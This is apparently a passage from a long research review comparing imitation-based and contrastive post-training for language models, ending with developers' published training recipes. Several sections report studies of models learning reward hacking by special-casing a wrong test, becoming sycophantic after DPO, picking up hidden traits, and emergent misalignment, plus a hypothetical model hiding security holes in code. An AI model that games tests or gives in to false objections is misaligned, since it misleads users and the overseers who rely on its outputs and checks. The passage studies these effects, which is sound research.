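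The code study violates the formula's assumption that chosen and rejected outputs are independent, because each rejected completion is a slightly altered copy of the chosen one. But that alone wouldn't make wrong code the optimum, so DPO's collapse was probably a failure of training. Likelihood displacement is a plausible cause. Razin and colleagues found that it was worst for pairs the model represents as similar, and that an SFT term on the chosen outputs prevented it in their tests. ORPO has such a term and did well on the same pairs. Its lead over SFT, 1.0 point for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger, is therefore a better estimate than DPO's score of what the rejected code could add when the chosen code was already the exact answer the test required.

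## What each signal carries into the model besides the intended behavior

Both kinds of training change a model in ways nobody selected for. Imitation teaches the model whatever the approved outputs have in common, including habits the selection check doesn't test for. Training on contrasts cancels out what approved and rejected outputs share and strengthens whatever separates them, even if the developer never noticed the difference. A method that teaches a skill well enough may therefore be a poor choice for safety.

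### How far selection can raise a bad output

Best-of-N can select an output only if it appears among the $N$ samples. An output with probability $p$ appears at least once with a probability of at most $Np$. A model that exactly imitates the selected outputs therefore gives no output more than $N$ times as often as before, however badly the reward model misjudges it. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability when no two outputs have the same score:

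$$\pi^{(N)}(y)=F(y)^N-F^-(y)^N\;\le\;N\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here $F(y)$ is the chance that a random sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The two differ by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, and the inequality follows because $a^N-b^N$ is at most $N(a-b)$ when $0\le b\le a\le 1$.

Suppose a coding model hides a security hole in one program in a million, and the reward model wrongly gives those programs the top score. After the model imitates the best of 16 samples, it hides a hole in at most 16 programs in a million.

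Limiting the average distance from the reference model protects much less against rare outputs. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference model is at most $\ln N-(N-1)/N$, or about 1.84 for 16 samples. Another model could stay within the same divergence and write the security hole into 16 percent of its programs, because the divergence is an average and the rest of its output could stay the same. At its optimum, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ and rewards between 0 and 1 can raise an output's probability by a factor of up to $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 22,000 for $\beta=0.1$. DPO's loss sets no limit on outputs missing from its pairs.

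The protection weakens as $N$ grows. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-N can overfit to the reward model's errors when $N$ is large, because it then draws rare outputs whose scores are too high.

The same kind of limit applies to a top fraction. Keeping the best fraction $q$ of a model's outputs makes each of them at most $1/q$ times as likely. Jessica Taylor used this idea in a 2016 paper to define *quantilizers*, agents that pick at random from the top fraction of some trusted distribution of actions. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that picking from the top 10 percent has at most 10 times the expected harm of picking from the whole distribution, and picking from the top 1 percent at most 100 times. This holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is. But if the trusted distribution already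 has a large expected harm, ten times that may be intolerable.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee is useful by splitting true performance into the designer's score and a part that the score omits. If the omitted part is never positive and lowers the original demonstrations' average performance by at most $k$, it lowers the quantilizer's by at most $k/q$. The guarantee weakens if the omitted part can also be positive. Suppose half the demonstrations each do 10 units of good, the other half each do 10 units of harm, and the score omits both. The omitted part averages zero across all the demonstrations, but it averages −10 if the filter happens to keep only the harmful half.

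Carey tested this by cloning the top-scoring fractions of human recordings on three control tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot was scored on leaning forward, but the real aim was to travel far without falling. Reinforcement learning exploited the score on all three tasks, and the clones did better than it by the true measure. Compared with cloning all the recordings, however, cloning only a top fraction clearly helped only on the hopping robot, using the top 1 percent. It did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, one of which, a pinball game, was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

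The limits also cover only a single round. After $k$ rounds, an output can be up to $N^k$ times as likely as at the start with best-of-N, and up to $1/q^k$ times as likely with keeping the top fraction. Five rounds of best-of-16 allow an increase of more than a millionfold, so the limit no longer protects against the security hole.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a softer kind of selection, which picks one of $K$ samples with probability proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is the sample's reward. Each round still multiplies an output's probability by less than $K$. After enough rounds, the model produces only the highest-scoring outputs that the original model could produce, in their original proportions. For very large $K$, the model after $t$ rounds is the same as the optimum of penalized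 reinforcement learning with $\beta=1/t$. Repeated selection thus gradually removes the protection that a single round provides. In the paper's image experiments, selecting by a classifier's confidence amplified the classifier's biases.

Mixing in original data can stop the compounding, and Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model's divergence from the original then stays bounded. Suppose 20 percent of each round's training data consists of picks from groups of four samples, and the rest comes from the original model. If an output is at most $m$ times as likely as at the start, the next round makes it at most $0.8+0.2\times4m$ times as likely. Starting from $m=1$, this bound never exceeds 4.

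These limits apply to a model that fits the selected outputs exactly. A real network learns from a finite sample and generalizes, so its behavior can also change on prompts that the selected outputs don't cover.

### What an imperfect check leaves behind

Even with exact fitting, a filter can't remove errors that its check accepts. Suppose a model is right 30 percent of the time, and the check passes every right answer and 10 percent of the wrong ones. The approved answers are then 30 percent of the total that are right and 7 percent that are wrong, so a model that imitates them is right

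$$\frac{0.30}{0.30+0.70\times0.10}\approx 81\%$$

of the time. The other 19 percent of its answers are all errors that the check accepts. Each of these errors is now 2.7 times as likely as before.

Another round of filtering changes nothing because every answer now passes, so the increase of 2.7 times doesn't compound. Training on contrasts with the same check doesn't remove the errors either, because GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero when the whole group passes. Reinforcement learning that rewards answers for passing the check can make the model worse, since a model that gives only errors the check accepts would earn the full reward. A penalty for moving away from the reference model prevents this by keeping the old proportions, which again gives 81 percent.

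Generalization could change this result in either direction. If the accepted errors resemble the rejected ones, making the rejected errors less likely may make the accepted ones less likely too. But the probability taken from the rejected errors may also go to the accepted ones, especially if they were already likely.

The kind of mistake the check makes matters more than the choice of training method. If the check passes a random 10 percent of errors each time, instead of always the same ones, another round of sampling and filtering raises accuracy from 81 to 98 percent. A different check that catches 90 percent of the remaining errors has the same effect. If the check always passes the same errors, it marks the trained model's answers as 100 percent correct, so the developer can't use it to measure the problem.

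### Traits that approved outputs carry

Harmless approved outputs can also teach an unwanted trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) named one form of this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. They told a model that it loved a certain animal, had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers. They then used SFT to train a fresh copy of the model, without that instruction, on 10,000 of these answers. In some settings, the new model named that animal far more often when asked for its favorite.

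Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way to transmit behavior. They trained the models with LoRA and varied its *rank*, which sets how many weights it adds. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving copy, it did so in 1 percent of answers at rank 2, 50 percent at rank 32 and 10 percent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It also mostly disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing. But Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so the explanation may not cover those results.

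A more practical risk is that approved answers contain reasoning the developer wouldn't approve of. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating that test's input as a special case. The researchers counted this as *reward hacking*, which means exploiting the test instead of solving the problem.

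They built the training data in four steps:

1. Add a system prompt that tells the model to pass the tests, even by special-casing the wrong one.
2. Sample ten answers per problem, and use a language model as a judge to select one that doesn't hack.
3. Remove any remaining hacks, including two or three that the judge missed and the researchers found by hand.
4. Delete the system prompt and run SFT on the remaining 146 honest answers.

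With the system prompt, the model had hacked 28 percent of the time, but the training data contained no hacks. The trained model still hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the system prompt stayed in the training data, training on the same answers made the model hack less.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest code. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent noted that one was wrong. The model may have learned to think about the tests unprompted and sometimes acted on those thoughts. Transfer that works only between copies of the same model doesn't fully explain the result, since the same data also made GPT-4o hack more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with, hacked less after the training, but still more than when the system prompt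 stayed in. Azarbal and colleagues didn't train on the code without the reasoning, which would have been a more direct test. They think this mechanism almost certainly doesn't explain why leading models hack tests today.

Deleting a prompt before training is common, and STaR does it with its hints. But a filter on final answers can then keep reasoning that made sense only because of the deleted text. Training on contrasts might have avoided the problem here. Reasoning about how to pass a wrong test is presumably more common in answers that hack, so making those answers less likely would also discourage the reasoning.

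Screening out harmful examples doesn't guarantee a safe model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists several studies in which training on harmless or unrelated data produced *emergent misalignment*, meaning harmful behavior well outside the subject of the training. Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

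### Sycophancy from neutral preference pairs

The clearest evidence on what contrasts carry into a model comes from the public training data of Olmo 3. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one when the user objects. They chose 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all 49 models in their study answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "I think you are wrong. Correct yourself".

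The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model did this 12.5 percent of the time after SFT and 31.6 percent after DPO. The rate stayed about the same through the reinforcement learning that followed. Nearly half of the preference pairs used delta learning, with Qwen3-32B writing every chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. For about half, GPT-4.1 chose between answers from a pool of 23 models. Blank and colleagues trained a model on each group separately. The rate was 38.1 percent with the delta-learning pairs and 21.1 percent with the pairs GPT-4.1 judged.

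Qwen3-32B gave in only 13.6 percent of the time, and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6 percent, so the trained model became much more sycophantic than either model it learned from. Copying can't explain this, but DPO's optimum depends on the ratio of how often a behavior appears in chosen and rejected outputs, and the chosen model gave in more than 20 times as often as the rejected one. When Blank and colleagues reversed the pairs, the trained model's rate fell to 0.6 percent.

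They repeated the training with other pairs of models from the same families. The table gives some of the results, with each model's own rate in parentheses. The starting model's rate was 12.5 percent.

| Chosen answers from | Rejected answers from | Trained model's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
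| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | 22.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |

Across all the pairs, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the trained model's rate ($R^2=0.76$). The chosen model's own rate predicted that rate poorly. For example, Qwen3-14B gave in less than half as often as the starting model, but training on a preference for Qwen3-14B's answers over Qwen3-0.6B's nearly tripled the trained model's rate.

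The ratio may not be the whole explanation, because larger models in these families were usually more sycophantic too. The effects of size and sycophancy can be separated only where the smaller model was more sycophantic. With OLMo 2, preferring that smaller model's answers raised the trained model's sycophancy rate, which fits the sycophancy explanation. But with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, the trained model gave in much more often when the larger model's answers were preferred, even though the larger model was slightly less sycophantic. Preferring a larger model's answers may therefore teach some broader habit that includes giving in to objections.

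Imitation had the same side effect to a lesser degree. SFT on the chosen answers raised the rate from 12.5 to 21.3 percent, less than half the rise from DPO, even with a learning rate five times as high. Six other contrastive methods raised it at least as much as DPO did. One of them, ORPO, raised it to 44.1 percent. ORPO's loss includes an SFT term on the chosen outputs, which helps prevent likelihood displacement but evidently doesn't prevent this side effect.

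A developer who read the preference data would probably not have seen the problem. Only 4 percent of the examples were multi-turn conversations, and only 11 of those involved the user correcting a fact. In all 11, both answers went along with a reasonable request. The data also appeared to discourage sycophancy. Chosen answers agreed with the user's stated view slightly less often than rejected ones did (5.9 against 6.4 percent, as rated by a language model). When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false belief, it was chosen only 10.6 percent of the time.

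Removing training pairs suspected of causing sycophancy didn't help. Blank and colleagues compared the model's internal activations before and after DPO to find the change associated with giving in, and ranked the pairs by how closely they matched it. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs had reduced a different unwanted behavior by 63 percent, but here removing 60,000 had little effect. Another method, meant to select the 25,000 pairs most likely to cause sycophancy, did no better than random selection under Olmo 3's training settings.

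The amount of data helps explain this. Training on 10,000 random delta-learning pairs gave a rate of 14.3 percent, 50,000 gave 27.3 percent, and 75,000 gave 31.1 percent, about the same as the full dataset. If every pair contributes a little, filters that remove 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs leave more than enough to produce the whole effect.

Harmful influence is sometimes concentrated in certain examples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that training on one selection of 5 percent of its harmful examples gave a misalignment rate of up to 60 percent, while another selection of the same size gave only 20 percent. Filtering individual examples could help in such cases.

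Blank and colleagues suggest balancing the sources, so that the models writing chosen and rejected answers are about equally sycophantic, though a developer can only balance traits that someone has thought to measure. A judge choosing from a large pool balances the sources to some extent. In the original Tülu 3 training, which used such a pool, sycophancy fell from 11.4 to 7.0 percent during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced the pool's answers with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, sycophancy rose to 27.0 percent.

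When the user named a specific wrong answer, Olmo 3 gave in 97.5 percent of the time before DPO and 96.7 percent after, so the rate had almost no room to rise. The increase in sycophancy appears only under weaker pressure, where the model gave in less often before DPO.

### Refusals and labels for bad text

The strongest reason to expect that good examples aren't enough is that safety often depends on what a model must never do. A collection of helpful, harmless conversations doesn't show how to respond to a request for a poison. As in Gold's theory, examples that obey a prohibition are also consistent with there being no prohibition.

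A trainer can fill this gap without negative weights, because a refusal is an output the model can imitate. Training only on refusals could make the model refuse a harmless question about which garden plants are poisonous, but the trainer can prevent that by adding helpful answers to harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. Together, these examples can teach the model which prompts to refuse, even though it only imitates them. Preference pairs add a contrast between two answers to the same prompt. They can help if one answer refuses and the other complies, but Razin and colleagues found that pairs of two refusals can instead make a model refuse much less.

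Rare failures are difficult for both methods. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a random sample of 1,000 answers has about a 90 percent chance of containing none. In that case, there is no dangerous answer to filter out or to penalize in a contrast. The trainer has to search for the failure deliberately, and can then use it as a rejected output or write a better response for the model to imitate.

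A third option is to train on bad text but label it as bad. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak and colleagues (2023) compared this with filtering in small language models trained from scratch. The unwanted text was toxic language, personal information or badly formatted code. They put a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment, and later asked the model for good text. Of the methods they compared, labeling gave the best overall trade-off between avoiding unwanted text and preserving the model's abilities.

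This method gives no text a negative weight. If the model fitted its data perfectly, asking for good text would give the same result as training on the good text alone. The same is true of the positive labels that Physical Intelligence uses for its robots. The advantage must come from better generalization, because the model learns language from all of the text and also learns what distinguishes good text from bad. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) supports this view, reporting that adding some toxic text to a small model's pretraining made it easier to steer the model away from toxicity afterward.

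Studies of trait transfer suggest that an accurate label can also limit where a trait appears. In Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, training on honest answers increased hacking only when the researchers deleted the prompt that had encouraged it. When they left the prompt in, it provided another explanation for the reasoning about tests. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, a model trained under one system prompt on numbers from a wolf-loving model mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers under that prompt and 0.9 percent under another.

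Labelling poses a safety risk, though, because the model still learns to produce the bad text. Someone who can set the label, or find a prompt with the same effect, can ask for that text. A developer who wants a model to lack some dangerous knowledge has to filter it out of the training data.

### The "Via Negativa" argument

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that developers should mainly teach models what people reject. In Cheng's account, judgments about which response is better mix accuracy, tone, length and much else, in proportions that vary with the situation. No finite set of comparisons can capture all that, so models learn surface features such as agreement with the user. People can check for specific faults, such as a false statement or a broken rule, one at a time. Each new prohibition shrinks the set of allowed responses without readmitting any that were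 already excluded, so according to Cheng, enough prohibitions leave only acceptable responses.

Prohibiting errors doesn't guarantee a good answer. An empty reply contains no false statements and breaks no safety rule, so prohibitions of that kind don't exclude it. Excluding it takes a rule such as "do not leave the question unanswered", which is a demand for a good answer phrased as a prohibition. There are also too many possible errors to prohibit one by one. Ruling out a thousand wrong answers to a math problem leaves endless others, unless the model generalizes from them.

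Cheng presents no experiments and relies partly on Zhu and colleagues' finding that training on failures alone nearly matched PPO. This finding is weak evidence of a deep difference between positive and negative knowledge, because rewarding successes and penalizing failures have the same average effect when fresh samples are unlimited.

Cheng predicts that more capable models within a family will agree less often with users' false claims. Measurements by Blank and colleagues allow a rough test, with size standing in for capability. When the user objected without naming another answer, the rate of giving in rose with size in the Llama family, from 24.2 to 44.9 percent, and from 0.6 to 13.6 percent between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, contrary to the prediction. It fell only in OLMo 2. When the user named a specific wrong answer, which is closer to what Cheng describes, the largest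 model in each family gave in less often than the smallest, as predicted. The rate fell from 59 to 54 percent in Qwen3, from 97 to 75 percent in Llama and from 98 to 53 percent in OLMo 2.

The Olmo 3 results support Cheng's criticism of vague comparisons. The pairs indicated only that one model's answers were preferable to another's, and the trained model picked up a trait nobody had intended to reward. But the results don't support negative training signals as such, because adding the rejected answers made the model more sycophantic than imitation alone did. Nobody had judged those answers to be wrong in any particular way, so lowering their probability discouraged whatever the smaller model happened to do more often, including standing by a correct answer.

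Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive examples, and proposes prohibitions mainly for safety, accuracy and logical consistency. This narrower proposal is more plausible and doesn't require negative weights. In Constitutional AI, which Cheng cites as an example to follow, an AI system criticizes its own responses against written principles and revises them, and the developer can then train it to imitate the revisions. The prohibitions determine which outputs are good enough to copy, but the system still learns them by imitation.

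## What developers' published training recipes use

Developers who train large models usually use both methods. Their technical reports describe pipelines that use filtered imitation, reinforcement learning and sometimes DPO in turn. These reports are good evidence of what a developer found worth paying for, but weaker evidence of why a stage helped, because developers seldom repeat an expensive run with one stage left out. The reports come mostly from developers who release their models' weights. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) note in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* that the training methods behind leading proprietary models remain opaque.

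Developers generally report using filtered imitation to give a model a starting point, to transfer what a model learned through reinforcement learning to a fresh model, and to merge several models into one. They use contrastive training between these stages to improve performance further.

### Early recipes

OpenAI trained several of its GPT-3-era models, including text-davinci-002, with a method it called FeedME, which was SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had scored 7 out of 7. It trained the next version, text-davinci-003, with reinforcement learning against a reward model.

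Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models (2023) with both imitation and contrasts. The first four rounds after supervised fine-tuning used only imitation of the best samples, as picked by a reward model, and the fifth added reinforcement learning with PPO. Only the largest model generated samples, which the smaller ones then imitated. When Meta trained one round only on the newest model's samples, the model got worse at writing rhymes, so later rounds also used the best samples from earlier rounds.

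Meta ran six rounds of post-training for Llama 3 (2024). In each round, a reward model picked the best of typically 10 to 30 samples per prompt, and Meta used these in SFT before running DPO. Meta found that DPO needed less compute than PPO and produced models that followed instructions better. It also added a small SFT term on the chosen answers to keep their probability from falling, a problem that Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement.

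### Reinforcement learning finds, imitation carries over

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the most influential recent recipe. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to its base model, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. During 10,400 training steps, the model generated about 5.3 million answers, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

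DeepSeek then built R1 in four stages:

1. It sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept the correct and readable ones, had people and another model rewrite them in a more natural style, and ran SFT on a few thousand of the results.
2. It applied GRPO to reasoning problems, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. It sampled from the resulting model and kept about 600,000 correct and readable answers. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and ran SFT on everything.
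4. It applied GRPO again, with answer checks for reasoning and reward models for general requests.

The table shows the scores after each stage. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and Aider-Polyglot tests code editing.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Aider-Polyglot | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 12.2 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 (SFT) | 59.0 | 6.7 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
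| After stage 2 (GRPO) | 74.0 | 25.6 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 (SFT) | 78.1 | 44.8 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| After stage 4 (GRPO) | 79.8 | 53.3 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Stage 3 is the most informative for comparing the two methods. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that DeepSeek restarted from the base model here instead of continuing from stage 2. Imitation alone therefore raised the base model's score on AIME problems from about 16 percent to 78 percent, slightly above the model whose answers it copied. The new model didn't need to see any failures to reach that level, but the source of its answers had learned from failures. DeepSeek doesn't report whether repeatedly filtering the base model's own answers could have produced an equally good source. That is a reasonable question, at least for shorter reasoning, because Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT++ nearly tied with GRPO.

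Imitation also let DeepSeek select for qualities that the answer check didn't measure. DeepSeek removed solutions with mixed languages or very long paragraphs, and in stage 1 it trained on text that people had helped to rewrite. Reinforcement learning on a model's own samples can't use rewritten text in this way. After stage 1, though, the model's AIME score was 19 points below R1-Zero's, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the dataset.

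Stage 4 mostly improved answers to general requests. The score on AlpacaEval 2 rose 25 points, but this probably overstates the improvement, because a language model judges that test and DeepSeek had also trained its helpfulness reward model on a language model's judgments. The score on IF-Eval, which uses rules to check whether a model followed instructions, rose 5 points. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, after finding that longer training with them led the model to exploit them.

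DeepSeek also compared the methods on a smaller, 32-billion-parameter model. It scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024 after imitating R1's answers and 47.0 percent after reinforcement learning. The first version copied a much stronger model while the second learned on its own, so the result doesn't show that selection is better than contrast, but it does explain why developers of small models often begin with imitation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes SFT on heavily filtered reasoning from existing models as a fast way to reach strong behavior before reinforcement learning.

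The same approach works for agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. For *Marathoner* (2026), the developers had Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks in each of three agent programs. They kept between 13,000 and 14,200 successful runs from each program to train a 9-billion-parameter model. If Kimi K3 attempted each task once per program, they discarded about three quarters of the runs.

Tencent's *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for robots and other physical agents, closely follows R1's pattern. After SFT, GRPO trains the model to reason at length. Tencent then samples four answers per question from this model and keeps those that pass the same check GRPO used and whose reasoning a language model judges coherent. It gives preference to questions on which the remaining answers agree. Tencent uses the resulting set of about a million examples to retrain the clean pretrained checkpoint,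 and then applies GRPO again.

In the second round of GRPO, Tencent trains one copy of the model on tasks with graded scores, such as pointing at an object, and another on tasks with right-or-wrong answers, such as multiple-choice questions. It then merges their parameters into one model. Tencent says it trains the copies separately because the graded tasks reward short, precise answers, while the others benefit from longer reasoning.

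Tencent gives two reasons for the imitation stage: reinforcement learning takes a lot of resources to produce reasoning on a large scale, and continuing from the reinforcement-trained model would preserve its narrow range of outputs. The evaluation tests neither reason, because it compares the finished model with other models and not with versions that skipped a stage. Singh and colleagues provide some support for the second reason, having found that retraining the base model each round transferred better to other tasks. The preference for questions with consistent answers is more doubtful, because it favors questions the model already answers reliably, whereas Chaudhry's largest gains from GRPO came from hard ones.

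### Merging specialists

When one model is trained on many subjects at once, progress in one can interfere with progress in another. Several developers therefore train a separate specialist for each subject and merge the specialists afterward. Filtered imitation is one way to merge them.

The short-video company Kuaishou describes this approach in its *OneReason Technical Report* (2026). Its model reads a user's history, reasons about the user's interests and suggests videos, products, advertisements or live streams. Kuaishou used GRPO to train a specialist for each of these four areas. It then combined the specialists' successful suggestions and the reasoning behind them into one set and ran SFT on it. The table shows the percentage of items users later engaged with that were among the model's 64 suggestions.

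| Training | Video | Product | Advertisement | Live stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.06 | 1.65 | 3.41 | 14.32 |
| GRPO on all four areas together | 0.14 | 3.79 | 5.86 | 16.03 |
| Four GRPO specialists | 0.15 | 3.87 | 7.39 | 18.62 |
| Merged by filtered imitation | 0.24 | 4.19 | 7.50 | 18.35 |
| Merged by on-policy distillation | 0.18 | 4.11 | 7.19 | 18.89 |

Kuaishou first trained a model with GRPO on all four areas together, then used filtered imitation to merge the specialists' abilities into it. The merged model beat the GRPO model it started from, and it beat the specialists in three areas. This comparison shows the value of adding a stage with specialists' data, but it doesn't test whether filtering can replace reinforcement learning.

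The advantage over mixed GRPO nearly disappeared when the model could make only one suggestion. Kuaishou attributes this to GRPO concentrating probability on a few suggestions, while imitation preserves a wider range. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, where training on successes alone reduced the number of problems a model could solve when given many attempts. One difference is that their model kept reinforcing its own successes, while Kuaishou's copied a fixed set from other models.

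Kuaishou did test one change to how GRPO uses failures, which was to reduce the weight of every miss. Without this change, training was more likely to collapse and the model produced more invalid item codes. Kuaishou reasons that misses would otherwise dominate the update because most suggestions miss. But GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, so hits and misses start with equal total weight, and the reduction gives hits more than half. Le Roux and colleagues' method worked best with most of the weight on failures, although it also tapered the penalties. The right balance evidently depends on the task and on how the method limits its penalties.

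The last row of the table uses *on-policy distillation*. The student model writes an answer, and a teacher model computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The weight on token $y_t$ is

$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.2, the weight is about −1.1, so training makes the token less likely. With the probabilities reversed, the weight is about +1.1. On-policy distillation aims to copy the teacher, but it counts as a contrastive method because some of its weights are negative. Unlike GRPO with an answer check, it weights each token separately, and it stops changing the model once the student and teacher agree.

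DeepSeek adopted this method in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek trains each specialist with SFT and then GRPO, and merges more than ten of them into one model with on-policy distillation. This replaced its previous model's mixed reinforcement learning stage. DeepSeek writes that distillation avoids much of the damage often caused by mixed training or by averaging the specialists' weights, but its account of the method includes no comparison to support this.

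A controlled test partly supports the claim. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, trained specialists from Qwen3-8B on three sets of math problems, then merged them in various combinations. Both distillation and mixed reinforcement learning improved the average score on the two easier benchmarks. On three harder ones, distillation left the model 11.2 points below its starting level, and mixed reinforcement learning 15.7 points below. The researchers had grouped the benchmarks partly by whether the specialists themselves had got worse on them, so some loss on the harder group was expected, though this matters less for comparing the two ways of merging. They didn't test merging by filtered imitation.

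When Wang and colleagues used the larger Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the student nearly matched it on the easier benchmarks but still scored 3 points below its own starting level on the harder ones. Combining a capable teacher with broader training data eliminated this loss.

### A recipe with some stages tested

Liu and colleagues provide more evidence about individual training stages than most developers do. Their Instella-MoE is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to 6 of 64 small subnetworks, called experts. After SFT, they trained it with DPO on pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Accuracy fell below its level after SFT, which hadn't happened when they used the same recipe on a model without experts.

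They traced the problem to load balancing, a mechanism that adjusts the router so that all the experts get used. Its settings suited the much higher learning rates of earlier stages. DPO changed the top-ranked expert for 54 percent of tokens with load balancing on, and 5 percent with it off. Turning it off made DPO useful. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether rejected answers help, and other disappointing DPO results could have similar technical causes.

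The table follows the model through its later stages. The average covers 11 benchmarks.

| Stage | Average | IF-Eval | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, final examples chosen at random | 72.9 | 76.7 | 67.7 |
| SFT, final examples chosen from the model's errors | 74.4 | 81.5 | 71.4 |
| DPO | 75.0 | 77.1 | 73.2 |
| GRPO on instruction following | 74.0 | 84.1 | 65.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 75.7 | 83.7 | 73.4 |

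GRPO improved the skill it trained but damaged others. For the last stage, Liu and colleagues went back to the DPO model and trained it with the GRPO model as its teacher on instruction-following prompts and a frozen copy of itself as its teacher on everything else. This kept almost all of the gain without the loss in mathematics. DPO also raised the AlpacaEval 2 score, which isn't in the average, from 40.9 to 46.8. The benchmarks did not test sycophancy, which Blank and colleagues found increased after DPO on answers from the same two Qwen models.

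The largest gain in the average came from a change within SFT. Liu and colleagues had the model answer a set of test questions, and a judge model described what was wrong with each failed answer and what training data would help. A larger model turned these descriptions into search queries, which were used to select most of the math and code examples for the last phase of SFT. This added 1.5 points over choosing the same number of examples at random, while all the later stages together added 1.3. The failed answers only guided which good examples the model imitated and were not included in the loss.
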